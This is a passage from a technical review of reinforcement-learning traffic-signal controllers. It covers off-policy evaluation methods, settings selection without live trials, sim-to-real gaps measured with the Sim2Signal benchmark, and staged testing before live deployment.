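An agency that has trained a controller from its records still has to decide whether to let it run a junction. The studies described so far tested their controllers in a simulator, which an agency with only its records may not have. Off-policy evaluation instead uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how well another would perform.

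### Reweighting the hours that match

Importance sampling keeps the recorded outcomes and changes how much each one counts. It uses the same ratio as OffLight, the new policy's probability π of taking the recorded action divided by the old controller's probability β. For decision t, this is

ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ)

and the estimate for a run of H decisions is

value = average over recorded runs of [ ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_H × total reward ]

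This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the data collection were repeated many times, as long as the analyst knows β and β is above zero for every action the new policy might take. However, its high variance is a problem.

Suppose a junction chose between two timing plans by coin toss every five minutes, and the new policy always chooses one plan in each state. For each decision, the ratio of the new policy's probability of making the recorded choice to the coin's is 2 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. An hour's weight is the product of its 12 ratios, so the hour counts only if all 12 choices match, which happens on average once in 2¹², or 4,096, hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so it yields about two usable hours, each with a weight of 4,096.

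If the new policy would produce an average delay of 25 seconds in every hour, the estimate is 11.7 seconds when the year contains one matching hour, 23.4 when it contains two and 35.1 when it contains three. There is a 12% chance that the year contains no matching hours, in which case the estimated delay is zero, the best possible score.

Two refinements help somewhat. Per-decision importance sampling leaves out the ratios for decisions made after each reward, because a later decision can't affect an earlier delay. The estimate for the first five-minute interval can then use 4,380 matching hours and the estimate for the sixth about 137, but the twelfth still has only two. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, so with two matching hours it averages them. It has some bias in small samples, which shrinks as data accumulate, but its variance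 is usually much lower. The estimate is undefined when no hours match.

Complete matches are more common when the new policy differs only slightly from the old controller. If the old controller made the new policy's choice 90% of the time, 28% of hours would match completely, or about 2,470 a year. Complete matches are much rarer across networks. If two junctions together make 24 decisions an hour and each recorded decision was a coin toss, a complete match occurs about once in 1,900 years.

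### Records that allow no reweighting

A coin toss is a favorable case, because real signals hardly ever choose at random. Under a timetable or any other fixed rule, β is 0 for every action the rule did not prescribe, so the coverage gap leaves no data on those actions to reweight. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that importance weighting cannot identify actions outside the support of a deterministic log.

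The records that are easiest to collect are therefore the least useful here. Kunjir and colleagues describe data from a cyclic signal plan as commonplace and easy to gather. Such a plan runs its phases in a fixed order, so in a cycle of 11 equal phases, the chance that a given phase runs twice in a row is zero. Using 1/11 as β would wrongly put that chance at 1/121.

Internet companies can judge a new policy from logged data because they randomise their systems' choices and record the probability of each one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes Facebook's Horizon platform, which stores every action with its probability and runs six estimators on the log before any user sees a new policy. A traffic signal's event log records which light was green, but not how likely another choice was.

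A city that varied its timings at random would also have to choose the probability of each timing. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out which action probabilities minimize the error of a later estimate for recommendation systems. *Optimal Treatment Allocation for Efficient Policy Evaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2023) plans data collection for comparing two ways of dispatching ride-hailing drivers. In a simulator built from a platform's data, its plan gave smaller errors than the alternatives after seven or ten days.

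At a junction, the amount of usable data depends heavily on how long each random choice lasts. Tossing a coin once an hour to choose between the old and the new policy would give about 4,380 usable hours a year instead of two. But the new policy would then control the junction half of the time, which would make this a live trial.

### Estimating values, with or without weights

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the product of ratios. It fits a value function to the record, using the action that the new policy would take next:

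Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

The policy's estimated value is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the starting states. Unlike Q-learning, this update has no maximum, so it doesn't systematically select overestimated values. It also uses every record, which keeps the variance low. The bias comes from the network's estimates for unrecorded actions. In the example with three green times, the straight line would give a delay of 18 seconds for the 40-second green instead of the true 35.

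An analyst can also fit a model of the traffic and run the policy in it. This method has the same kind of bias, and errors can build up from one predicted step to the next. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a simple version that, much like A-DAC, uses the k most similar recorded state-action pairs, and copies the outcome of one of them. It also notes that few researchers have used such simulators to guide deployed systems with little data.

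Doubly robust estimators combine a fitted Q with the ratios. For a single decision,

value = average of [ Q(s, π(s)) + ρ · (r − Q(s, a)) ]

In the same example, 20 of the 100 recorded intervals had a 30-second green, with an average reward of −24. Suppose the fitted Q wrongly predicts −27 for a 30-second green. For a policy that always gives 30 seconds, ρ is 5 in those 20 intervals and 0 in the other 80. The correction is 20 × 5 × 3 / 100 = 3, which raises the estimate from −27 to −24. For a policy that always gives 40 seconds, every ρ is 0 because no recorded interval had a 40-second green. The estimate therefore stays at the fitted Q's −18, and the agency could not tell from the result that this figure is a guess.

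For longer runs, the method applies the same correction at each decision, working backwards from the last. It is unbiased if either the ratios or the Q-function is correct. An accurate Q-function also lowers the variance, because the ratios multiply only its errors.

Another approach replaces the product with a single ratio, w(s, a) = d(s, a)/μ(s, a), whose largest value is the concentrability coefficient C. The policy's value is the average of w · r, divided by 1 − γ. The error grows far more slowly with the number of decisions, but the program has to estimate w, and the state must include everything that affects what happens next.

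The economics survey compared these methods on an invented problem about home visits to families, with five states and two actions, for which the true value can be calculated exactly. The bias and standard deviation below come from 500 repetitions, each with 2,000 recorded runs of 16 decisions. The last column gives the typical error relative to the true value with 500 runs of 64 decisions.

| Method | Bias | Standard deviation | Error at 64 decisions |
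|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | +0.13 | 1.55 | 285% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | +0.00 | 0.60 | 206% |
| Weighted importance sampling | +0.05 | 0.46 | 29% |
| Doubly robust | −0.02 | 0.37 | 124% |
| Single ratio w | +0.01 | 0.21 | 13% |
| Learned model (here the same as fitted Q evaluation) | +0.00 | 0.11 | 3% |

The bias of 0.13 for plain importance sampling is probably due to chance, since the theoretical value is zero and 500 repetitions give a standard error of 0.07. The learned model did best partly because the problem had only five states, so the model could be fitted by counting. When the survey used a model of the wrong form, the model's bias rose to 0.38, while the doubly robust estimate stayed close to the truth on average.

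Wrong probabilities for the old controller's actions caused larger errors. The doubly robust estimator's bias was still only 0.08, but its typical error rose from 0.76 to 6.4. Double robustness limits bias, which is the average error over many repetitions, but a city has only one record, and it usually doesn't include the probabilities.

High variance may also fail to show up in the data. In the home-visit problem, the variance of the weights is 2.8 after four decisions and 5.8 billion after 64. At five minutes per decision, 64 decisions would cover a little over five hours of signal control. When the survey estimated this variance from 100,000 simulated runs, the result was lower for 64 decisions than for 32, which is impossible for the true variance, because the runs with enormous weights were too rare to appear. An analyst with a real log would also see a small spread and could be falsely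 reassured.

Even a properly randomised record may not show which policy is better. The survey describes a trial that randomised activity suggestions on people's phones up to five times a day for 42 days. The analysis covered 37 people, giving at most 7,770 decisions, slightly fewer than one junction would produce in a month of five-minute steps. Sending suggestions only at home or work looked better than sending none, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

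### Choosing settings without a trial

Offline methods have settings, such as the penalty weight in CQL, which changed the recommended green time in the earlier example. Choosing a setting requires scoring the policy that each option produces. If the scores come from a simulator, as they did for the main results of the bus study, the controller still depends partly on the simulator and is exposed to its errors.

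Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, criticise the widespread practice of tuning extensively in the environment used for the final test without documenting it. They propose counting the trials. For each algorithm, they train 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range, then repeatedly pick eight at random. A selection program tries these eight, one episode at a time. The score is the true average performance of the policy it rates highest after a given number of trials.

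No algorithm did well on all nine datasets, which came from simulated robots and mazes. ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC, ranked first for at least one number of trials on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Outside the robot-locomotion tasks, MOPO, MOReL and another method with a learned model never ranked above sixth out of ten and did not beat cloning. MOPO and MOReL had also failed at the simulated roundabout.

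More trials sometimes made the choice worse at first. Jackson and colleagues found that some policies had a lower average than their rivals but a higher best result, and the selection program became more likely to choose one of these during its first round. At a junction, a trial might be one morning peak. Trying eight controllers on five weekday mornings each would take eight weeks, and one that happened to run on a quiet morning could lead for some time. Adding candidates also raises the minimum expected loss from choosing with a fixed number of trials, according to a derivation in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

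Off-policy evaluation could rank the candidates without trials, but most evaluators have settings that must also be chosen. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, and report that fitted Q evaluation often diverges on policies trained with CQL.

In ordinary prediction, an analyst would compare settings on data held back from training. That doesn't work directly for value functions, as van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain. The obvious check is how closely Q(s, a) matches r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) on the held-out records. But the squared mismatch has two parts:

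average squared mismatch = average squared error of Q in the update equation + average variance of [ r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

The variance is smaller for a candidate value function that understates the differences between states. Suppose each five-minute interval is equally likely to bring light traffic, with a delay of 11 seconds, or heavy traffic, with a delay of 31 seconds, whatever the signal does. With γ at 0.95, the true values are −410 for light traffic and −430 for heavy traffic. A wrong candidate gives −415 and −425. The average squared mismatch is 90 for the true values and 48 for the wrong ones, so the check selects the wrong candidate.

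Van der Laan and colleagues avoid squaring the noise by multiplying each mismatch by the difference between two candidates and then averaging, so that random ups and downs cancel. In the example, the average is 0 for the true values and 25 for the wrong ones. With more than two candidates, the method compares every pair, subtracts a penalty for large differences and chooses the candidate with the best worst-case score. On standard test problems, it was competitive with the tournament method that Liu, Zhao and colleagues had proposed, and it was often more accurate on the hopping robot.

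Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train several models of the environment, run the policy in each and use the median result as the forecast. For a simulated running robot, the average error was 120 points, compared with 470 for fitted Q evaluation. For the hopping robot, it was 70, compared with 550. The figures for the running robot cover only the datasets on which the method was well calibrated according to its own diagnostic. The researchers also collected their data to cover a broad range of states and actions, which few traffic logs do.

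Fellows and colleagues then used a similar forecast to choose settings for existing algorithms on data with less variety. The forecast had a strong, statistically significant correlation with actual performance in 18 of 28 tasks. In four of the five tasks compared, matching its choices through live trials took 5,000 to 36,000 extra steps, or 17 to 125 days at a junction if each step lasted five minutes. They accept that the forecasts are biased when coverage is poor, and they rely on disagreement among the models as a warning. As with MOPO, this warning can fail because the models can agree and still be wrong.

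The economics survey tested how the type of record affects the ranking. The task was to rank six discount policies for a simulated seller from 500 recorded runs. When the log contained purely random discounts, the rankings from fitted Q evaluation had a correlation of −0.04 with the true ones. The correlation was −0.33 with a log from the seller's usual rule plus some random choice, and 0.70 with a log from a mixture of seven past policies. Random discounts covered every action, but they never let customers get used to full prices, and the best policy spent most of its time with customers who were used to them.

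Randomly varying a green time by a few seconds would have the same limitation, because it hardly changes the queues. An agency that retimes its signals every few years would benefit from keeping the logs from each plan, because they cover different traffic conditions, but the analyst would have to allow for changes in demand between the periods.

### What replayed traffic can test

An engineer can find some faults without estimating performance, by replaying stored sensor readings to the new controller in their original order and saving its decisions. Any green shorter than the legal minimum, or any pair of conflicting greens at the same time, is a definite fault. Chen and colleagues list assurance about such standards, and a strategy for failed detectors, among the conditions for deployment. To test how the controller handles a failed detector, the engineer can blank out one detector during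 a recorded rush hour and check whether that approach gets too little green time.

Replay can also expose unstable switching. If adding one vehicle to a count of 20 moves the green share from 40% to 60%, the controller is too sensitive to ordinary counting errors. Replay also shows how often the new policy agrees with the recorded decisions. The old controller's good decisions are some guide to the new policy if the two agree 90% of the time, but at 50% they are little help in predicting how it would perform over a whole hour.

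Traffic in a replay does not respond to the new controller. Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting, and the old controller gave them 20 seconds of green where the new one would give 35. On the road, the longer green might clear the queue. In the replay, the next reading still shows the vehicles left after 20 seconds, so the new controller may choose 35 seconds again and appear to overreact. More dangerously, a replay can make an unstable controller look stable. Such a controller might give one road such long greens that a queue builds on the other, then swing back and forth between them. The replay can hide this fault because the new controller's greens build no queues there. Shadow running on live data has the same limitation.

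Over weeks, drivers also respond to signal timings. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) simulates downtown Denver, with 28 controlled signals and drivers who can change route every 60 seconds. Seven control methods start from the same day, and each then produces its own 60-day history of signal timings and travel demand, whereas a replay of recorded traffic would give all seven the same demand.

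### The evidence behind a claimed deployment

No published study seems to have used off-policy evaluation to predict how a signal, ramp-metering or speed-limit controller would perform and then checked the prediction on the road. Bokade and Jin use importance ratios only to weight their training data, and they judge the resulting policies in a simulator. *A Causal Inference Approach to Eliminate the Impacts of Interfering Factors* uses road data to judge a signal system that was already in service.

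The closest work in transport concerns ride-hailing. *Causal Deepsets for Off-policy Evaluation under Spatial or Spatio-temporal Interferences* (2024) estimates the effect of passenger discounts when a discount in one area also affects other areas. Its test uses a simulator built from five days of records in one city. Neighbouring junctions interfere with each other similarly, because a longer green at one sends more traffic to the next. Signal logs lack the reward that every estimator needs, so an evaluation would have to use inferred delays, as Li and colleagues did for training.

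Claims that a learned controller is already in use need checking too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* asks for documentation of what the learned part controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how its operators measured its effect. The ride-hailing company DiDi's dispatch system meets this standard, as does BCOOLER, DeepMind's cooling controller, which ran in two commercial buildings and handed control back when it found no safe action. A share-trading study does not, because it only replayed recorded market data. A paper on advertising auctions also falls short, because it claims industrial use but documents only how it divided its dataset.

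By that standard, testing a signal controller in SUMO with real traffic counts produces simulator evidence, regardless of the paper's title. In the survey's cases, gains measured against a live comparison ranged from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while gains in simulations and replays of past data were tens of percent or even more than 100%. Li and colleagues' 1.9% improvement over an adaptive system falls within the live range, so at least its size is believable.

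The survey found no confirmed production system in which CQL, IQL or an offline method with a learned model acts as an unconstrained standalone controller. In the one case with CQL, the algorithm tunes the parameters of an existing bidding rule, and only those parameters go live. A traffic agency could similarly let an offline method choose the maximum green times of an actuated controller and leave the rest of its logic unchanged. It could measure the effect as DiDi does, by alternating between the old and new systems by time slot, since all drivers at a junction share one controller and can't be split between the two systems.

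## How much does a simulator-trained controller lose when conditions change?

Training in a simulator avoids the gaps in recorded data, but the program learns to control only simulated traffic. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when the resulting policy controls real traffic.

This loss is hard to measure on a street, so researchers often use a second simulator instead. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers in CityFlow and then ran them in SUMO under 33 different changes. The losses ranged from a few seconds per trip to complete gridlock.

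### Four ways a simulator can differ from the road

Al Rafi and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into four parts. One is the observation gap, in which the controller receives different data about the same traffic. For example, a simulator might report 24 waiting vehicles where a camera with a range of 100 metres would count 13. The tests limited detection to between 10 and 100 metres from the stop line, added random errors to the counts and made some detectors fail. A failed detector reports zero for the whole hour, so its lane looks empty even when vehicles are in it.

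In an action gap, the signal carries out the controller's choice late or not at all. Some signals show drivers a countdown and can change only when it ends. In tests of this delay, the controller chose a phase every 10 seconds, but the phase started 20 to 60 seconds later. Other tests used real signal rules from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, which limit which phases can follow each other. If the controller chose a forbidden change, the signal kept the current phase.

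A transition gap means that traffic responds differently to the same signal. In the simulated snow, vehicles accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6, so a car needs 27 seconds instead of 5 to reach 48 km/h. A green light that clears a queue in the training simulator may clear only half of it in the snow. The other settings represent rain and lightly or heavily loaded vehicles.

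A reward gap arises when the agency wants something that the simulator did not reward. The agency may care about carbon dioxide, near-collisions or fairness between approaches, while the controller has learned only to shorten queues. Such goals can be hard to define. The benchmark's first fairness score compared the number of vehicles served on each approach, so a gridlocked junction scored well because the number was close to zero on all of them. Al Rafi and colleagues then added a penalty for waiting.

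### From a few seconds to gridlock

The benchmark has ten road networks, two each from Tempe, Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou, with 1 to 16 signals per network. It tests two learned controllers: DQN, which estimates Q with a neural network, and PressLight, which builds on the MaxPressure rule. Al Rafi and colleagues first adjusted the vehicle settings until each controller had nearly the same average travel time in both simulators, with differences of 0.3 to 19 seconds. They then made their changes in SUMO and tried 18 remedies, each on the gaps it suited.

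The table gives the median extra travel time per vehicle, in seconds, calculated from the detailed results for DQN. For each change, it shows one of the better remedies.

| Change in the second simulator | No remedy | Remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal responds 20–60 seconds late | 466 | Delay prediction | 60 |
| Detectors cover only 10–100 metres | 322 | Reconstruction | 54 |
| Short range, count errors and failures together | 252 | Reconstruction | 74 |
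| Random errors in the counts | 102 | Reconstruction | 30 |
| Loaded vehicles or bad weather | 76 | Domain randomization | 46 |
| Failed detectors | 69 | Reconstruction | 138 |
| Forbidden phase changes | 61 | Domain randomization with action masking | 28 |

Some controllers failed completely, which the medians don't show. At the single junction in Bullhead City, a DQN controller that could see only the last 100 metres of each lane let 81 of about 1,370 vehicles through in an hour. Under MaxPressure, with the same limited view, the average trip took 123 seconds. The 100-metre range was the mildest setting, yet it is longer than detectors usually cover. According to the detector handbooks that Al Rafi and colleagues cite, loops usually cover up to about 35 metres and cameras about 60.

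When conditions stayed the same, DQN had shorter travel times than a fixed timetable with 30 seconds per phase on all ten networks. When the signal responded 20 seconds late, DQN had longer travel times than the timetable on all ten, and the best-known delay remedy made them shorter than the timetable's again on six. The delay doesn't affect the timetable's results, because a fixed timetable doesn't react to traffic.

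The order of the rows depends partly on how severe Al Rafi and colleagues made each change. A delay of 20 to 60 seconds is long for a signal without a countdown, while a 5% detector failure rate is mild. In a seven-month field study they cite, a quarter of 2,263 motorway loop detectors reported no data.

The reward gap needs a different measure because the goal changes. Al Rafi and colleagues compared each controller with one trained directly on the new goal in the second simulator. At the five single junctions, DQN's penalty was 1% to 27% higher than the reference controller's when the goal was mainly low emissions. When the goal was mainly fairness, its penalty ranged from 39% higher to 14 times as high. Shorter queues usually mean lower emissions, but a controller can keep the total queue short by making a few drivers wait a long time.

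### Predicting the delayed traffic and repairing the readings

The delay caused the largest losses but also had the most reliable remedy. Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting north–south, and the controller has already ordered 20 seconds of green for them that has not yet begun. A policy based only on the current queue will order more north–south green, which will begin after most of the queue has gone. Delayed-Q uses a learned model to predict the traffic after all pending orders have been carried out, then chooses the next phase for that traffic. A similar method, PRLight, makes the prediction in one step.

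Delayed-Q shortened trips in all 80 combinations of network, delay and controller, even though it always assumed a 20-second delay. Training with the delay was not enough without the prediction. At the single Tempe junction with a 20-second delay, the extra travel time was 373 seconds without any correction for the delay, 366 seconds with a method that trained under the delay but acted on current readings, and 24 seconds with Delayed-Q.

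Reconstruction applies a similar idea to faulty readings. A neural network learns to recover the original readings from artificially corrupted ones and passes its estimates to the policy. Four other remedies compress the readings into a code that should stay the same when the readings are corrupted. Al Rafi and colleagues found that reconstruction worked better on average, so it seems more useful to estimate the true count than to make the policy insensitive to errors.

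Failed detectors are an exception, because all six remedies increased the extra travel time. When each detector at the Cologne junction had a 50% chance of failing, the extra travel time was 60 seconds with no remedy and between 171 and 398 seconds with the remedies. This is probably because a zero from a broken detector looks just like an empty lane.

The detector-failure results are less certain than the others. At four of the five single junctions, DQN's travel time was exactly the same at a 5% failure rate as at 20%. The study used a single random seed, so the same detectors probably failed in both tests, and the loss in performance may depend more on which detectors failed than on the failure rate. The published queue lengths are also unreliable in these tests. In one Cologne test, only half the usual number of vehicles got through, yet the reported average queue was zero, presumably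 because the figure came from the failed detectors.

### Training for many kinds of traffic, or correcting one

Domain randomization randomly changes the simulator before each training episode. Drivers might keep a gap of one second in one episode and four in the next. This keeps the policy from adapting too closely to one kind of driver, and real traffic may fall somewhere in the range it was trained on. The method needs no data from the road, but a policy trained on such varied traffic may not work especially well for any one kind.

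The same method can help on one network and do harm on another. With the largest count errors, domain randomization cut DQN's extra travel time from 1,167 seconds to 15 at the Bullhead City junction, but raised it from 12 seconds to 47 at the Ingolstadt junction, which had the least congestion. On the 16-junction network in Hangzhou, it raised the extra time from 124 seconds to 420, even with the smallest count errors.

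Grounded action transformation (GAT), which comes from robotics, uses data from the road to correct the simulator during training. Da, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control*, adapted it to signals. When the policy chooses action a in state s, a forward model f, trained on road data, predicts the traffic that would follow on the road. An inverse model h, trained on simulator data, then looks for the action that would lead to the same traffic in the simulator:

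â = h(s, f(s, a))

The simulator carries out â, and the policy learns from the result as if a had produced it. Suppose a north–south green releases six vehicles in ten seconds in the simulator but only three on a snowy road. The inverse model might output a phase that gives green to just one of the two approaches, since this also releases about three. The policy then learns that it must hold the north–south green for longer. The match is rough because a signal has only a few phases, and none may release three vehicles from the right lanes.

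If the models are wrong about unfamiliar traffic, the substitute action can make the simulator less realistic. The uncertainty-aware version, UGAT, therefore estimates each substitute's uncertainty and keeps the original action if that reaches a threshold. Da and colleagues set the threshold to the average uncertainty in the previous round of training. The threshold adjusts as the models improve, but it is only relative to other substitutes, so UGAT will still accept the less uncertain ones even if the models are poor everywhere.

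JL-GAT, a version for networks, also takes neighbouring junctions into account. With heavily loaded vehicles on Cologne's three-junction network, DQN's extra travel time was 183 seconds with no remedy, 340 with GAT, 149 with UGAT and 61 with JL-GAT. But UGAT did better than JL-GAT with PressLight in simulated snow on the seven-junction Ingolstadt network, where the extra time was 109 seconds with UGAT and 191 with JL-GAT.

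Across all the vehicle and weather tests with DQN, the median extra time was 76 seconds with no remedy, 73 with GAT, 58 with UGAT and 46 with domain randomization. The GAT methods collected their data by running the policy in the second simulator for 100 one-hour episodes, which would take 20 weeks on a real street at one rush hour per weekday. Domain randomization had the lowest median without using any of this data.

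The benchmark also favours the remedies. For most gaps, Al Rafi and colleagues report the average of a remedy's five best evaluations in the second simulator, but only one evaluation of the untreated controller. An agency could choose the best five versions this way only by trying them on the road. Even with this advantage, some remedies did worse than no remedy.

The most successful remedy for the reward gap is to run several trial policies, infer from their overall scores how much weight the agency gives each goal, and retrain the policy in the simulator with those weights. The original policy remains an option, so the result can't be worse than that policy in these tests.

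### When the traffic demand changes

*Sim2Signal* uses the same traffic demand in both simulators. Kwesiga and colleagues tested changes in demand at an invented junction with the eight-phase structure that real US signals use. The phases form two rings, and the controller chooses one phase from each. A barrier separates the main-street phases from the cross-street phases, so both rings must switch streets together.

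The comparison was stricter than most because Kwesiga and colleagues used standard timing software to optimise an actuated controller for each demand pattern. On a pattern used in training, the learned controllers reduced average delay by 11% to 32% relative to this baseline, depending on the movement. The reductions were smallest for through traffic on the main street, at 11% to 14%, and reached 28% to 32% for through traffic on the cross street.

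One controller was trained on a single demand pattern, A, and the other on three patterns, A, B and C. The second needed about 1,250 simulated hours to reach stable performance, compared with about 500 for the first, but it performed almost as well as the first on pattern A.

The two controllers differed on pattern D, which neither had been trained on. The controller trained on one pattern caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight and turning left. The controller trained on three patterns did better than actuated control for most movements, especially the busy ones, but slightly worse for two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each. Its reward is based on the total delay of all vehicles, so long waits for a few drivers hardly change the total. The abstract leaves out these two left turns and describes the controller as "consistently outperforming"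 actuated control.

Pattern D was also closer to the second controller's training patterns. On Kwesiga and colleagues' measure of the difference between patterns, where 0 means identical, D is 0.603 from A but only 0.349 from B. On pattern E, which is 0.216 from A, both controllers did better than actuated control for most movements. Training on varied demand helps, but the tests don't show how a controller would perform on a pattern far from all those it was trained on.

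Over a whole day, a city would probably see smaller reductions than the 11% to 32% that Kwesiga and colleagues found. They left out light traffic, in which minimum green times set most of the timings, and traffic far above capacity, in which most phases run to their maximum. In those conditions, a learned controller has less room to improve on an actuated one. The simulated junction also has no right turns, the drivers follow SUMO's standard settings, and the controller always knows the exact number of vehicles in each lane.

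### A second simulator is still a simulator

Moving a policy from CityFlow to SUMO shows how the policy reacts to a known change, but it can't measure how much SUMO differs from a real street. Both simulators move vehicles by formulas, and a policy may exploit a simplification they share.

*Sim2Signal* also leaves out pedestrians, a serious omission for signal control because a pedestrian crossing can require a long minimum green on a side street with hardly any cars. Al Rafi and colleagues also leave to future work lane closures and tests that combine several of the four gaps, though a controller on a real street would probably face all four from the first day.

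Some simulations model a particular place closely. LemgoRL, for example, reproduces a real German junction and its control logic. But only a live test can show how much of the gap between simulation and road remains. For the speed-limit controller on Interstate 24, the simulator and the motorway did differ.

### What recorded data avoids, and how it can correct a simulator

Real records avoid much of this gap. The readings come from the installed detectors, with their errors and limited range, and they reflect how drivers respond to local rain and snow. An event log also shows when the lights changed, so it includes the effect of any delay or rule in the signal's equipment. But real records have the problems described earlier: missing rewards, untried actions, hidden reasons for past decisions and outdated demand.

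If simulated vehicles start moving too quickly, the simulator will underestimate the delay under most timing plans, but it may still rank the better plan first. Errors in estimates from recorded data are largest for untried plans, which can change the ranking. Offline controllers trained on simulated records could have both problems on a real street.

A small amount of real data can help correct a simulator. Even a log from a fixed timetable shows how quickly a queue starts to move. Suppose the north–south green lasts 36 seconds every weekday morning. The stop-line detector records when vehicles leave during those 36 seconds, in dry weather and in snow. An engineer can adjust the simulated drivers to match those departure times and then simulate a 45-second green, of which only the last nine seconds are outside the recorded data.

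One remedy in *Sim2Signal* automates this adjustment. It estimates five vehicle and driver settings, such as acceleration and the gap between vehicles, from runs in the second simulator, then trains the policy with them. In simulated snow at the single Tempe junction, it cut DQN's average travel time from 1,179 seconds to 214. The fixed timetable took 221 seconds, so most of this improvement only recovered performance that the learned controller had lost in the snow.

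Da and colleagues point out that the road data for GAT can also come from existing logs, which would avoid the 20 weeks of live runs. The forward model would then have the same gaps as the log. If the log had no examples of a phase running in heavy traffic, the model would have to extrapolate its effect, and the policy would train on that estimate unless the uncertainty check rejected it.

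## What tests and safeguards come before live control?

An agency can find many of a learned controller's flaws before letting it change a real light. It can test the controller in simulations that include many faults, connect it to real signal equipment, feed it live sensor data and let its future operators question its decisions. After that, the controller might run a few junctions for a few hours a day. At every stage, fixed rules in the equipment limit which lights the controller can show.

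Engineers already test conventional signals in simulators and on laboratory hardware, and researchers have started to do the same with learned controllers. A few pilots have gone on to live control. The other stages in the table are proposals, as are all the conditions for moving to the next stage or returning to an earlier one.

| Stage | Go on if | Go back if | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests in a calibrated simulator | Delay stays within an agreed margin of the present controller's under every fault | A fault that is likely on the street causes gridlock | Documented in research |
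| Real signal equipment, simulated traffic | The equipment runs for a week without a lost command or a wrong light | A fault leaves the signal without a working plan | Documented practice |
| Open-loop test on live data | Four weeks of readings arrive on time and resemble the training data | The safety guard would have corrected many decisions | Proposal |
| Operator acceptance | Every shift can restore the old plan in a drill | Operators see behaviour that nobody can explain | Proposal |
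| Closed-loop operation at a few sites, limited hours | Delay is no worse than before, and no queue blocks another junction | The signal keeps falling back to the old plan | Documented in a few pilots |
| Expansion | The results hold in another season and at another kind of junction | A new site fails any earlier test | Proposal |

### Stress tests in a simulator

The simulator comes first because it can run much faster than real time. In *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for a junction in the German town of Lemgo on 2,000 simulated rush hours of 70 minutes each. A single set of real signal equipment would need 97 days to run through that much traffic, but a cluster with 32 processor cores took about 90 minutes.

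Engineers first calibrate the simulator by adjusting it until it reproduces the counts and travel times measured at the site. Then they add faults. The changes in *Sim2Signal*, such as late signals, short-range detectors and snow, are a good start, but the tests should also include blocked lanes and emergency vehicles. Chen and colleagues point out that a signal typically needs several cycles to recover after interrupting its plan for a fire engine, and a learned controller may have been trained on few of the queues that form during that time.

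Testers should also run the present controller with the same faults, because snow slows traffic under any controller. If the learned controller gridlocks a junction where a simpler rule keeps traffic moving, as DQN did in Bullhead City, it should be retrained. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, since the simulator's simplifications may hide a problem.

### Real signal equipment with simulated traffic

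In most simulations, the learning program sets the lights directly. On the street, it has to send its output to the cabinet controller, a roadside computer with its own timers and rules. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation connects a real cabinet controller to simulated traffic. The simulator reads the lights from the controller and moves the vehicles accordingly.

*A Real-Time Simulation Environment for Evaluating Traffic Signal Systems* describes an early version that also sent simulated detections to the equipment. Its developers wanted to test details that simulators left out, such as how a signal returns to its plan after an emergency vehicle. Oregon's *HILS Instruction Manual* explains how to test real controllers in the laboratory before new timings are used in the field. In a related method, software-in-the-loop, the controller's program runs without the physical equipment. *Evaluation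 of Multiple Hardware and Software in the Loop Signal Controllers* describes both methods as standard and compares them at a single junction.

These tests usually involve a timing plan that engineers load in advance. A policy that picks a new phase every few seconds needs constant two-way communication. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026) set out to provide this in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, and they describe their testbed as the first of its kind. However, the earlier *Assessment of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Hardware in the Loop Simulation* tested MARLIN, a self-learning signal system, with an actual cabinet controller.

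In the 2026 testbed, a program between the policy and a commercial cabinet controller converts each choice into a pair of phases and checks the pair against a table of conflicts. It then sends the request and reads the lights ten times a second until the requested ones turn green, dropping any further commands in the meantime. Testing at this stage can show whether a policy handles dropped commands or continues as if they had taken effect.

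Each phase change took 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red. With a decision every 10 seconds, a policy that changed phase each time would spend half its time on yellow and red. The program added less than a millisecond on average, so computing speed is not the problem.

Zhang and colleagues mention a test of the error handling with scripted faults but report no results from it. They also don't measure delays or queues, so their experiment shows that commands reach the equipment but not that traffic improves. The laboratory cabinet had no traffic lights attached, and a test like this can't show how real detectors or drivers behave.

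The printed conflict table also contradicts its explanation. According to the text, a 1 marks two phases that conflict, but the 1s in the table mark the eight pairs that can safely run together. A program that followed both literally would block every safe pair and allow conflicting ones. The error is probably only in the write-up, since the testbed worked, but it is a good reason to request each of the 20 forbidden pairs on the equipment and check that it rejects them.

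### Live data and the control room

An open-loop test feeds live readings to the policy and records its decisions without applying them. As in a replay of recorded data, the traffic doesn't respond to those decisions, but the readings arrive as they would in service, sometimes late or incomplete. Chen and colleagues report that poor signal strength often causes data loss or delays, that agencies set up their detectors differently, and that video is less accurate at night and in bad weather. The test should therefore include some rush hours when it is dark and raining.

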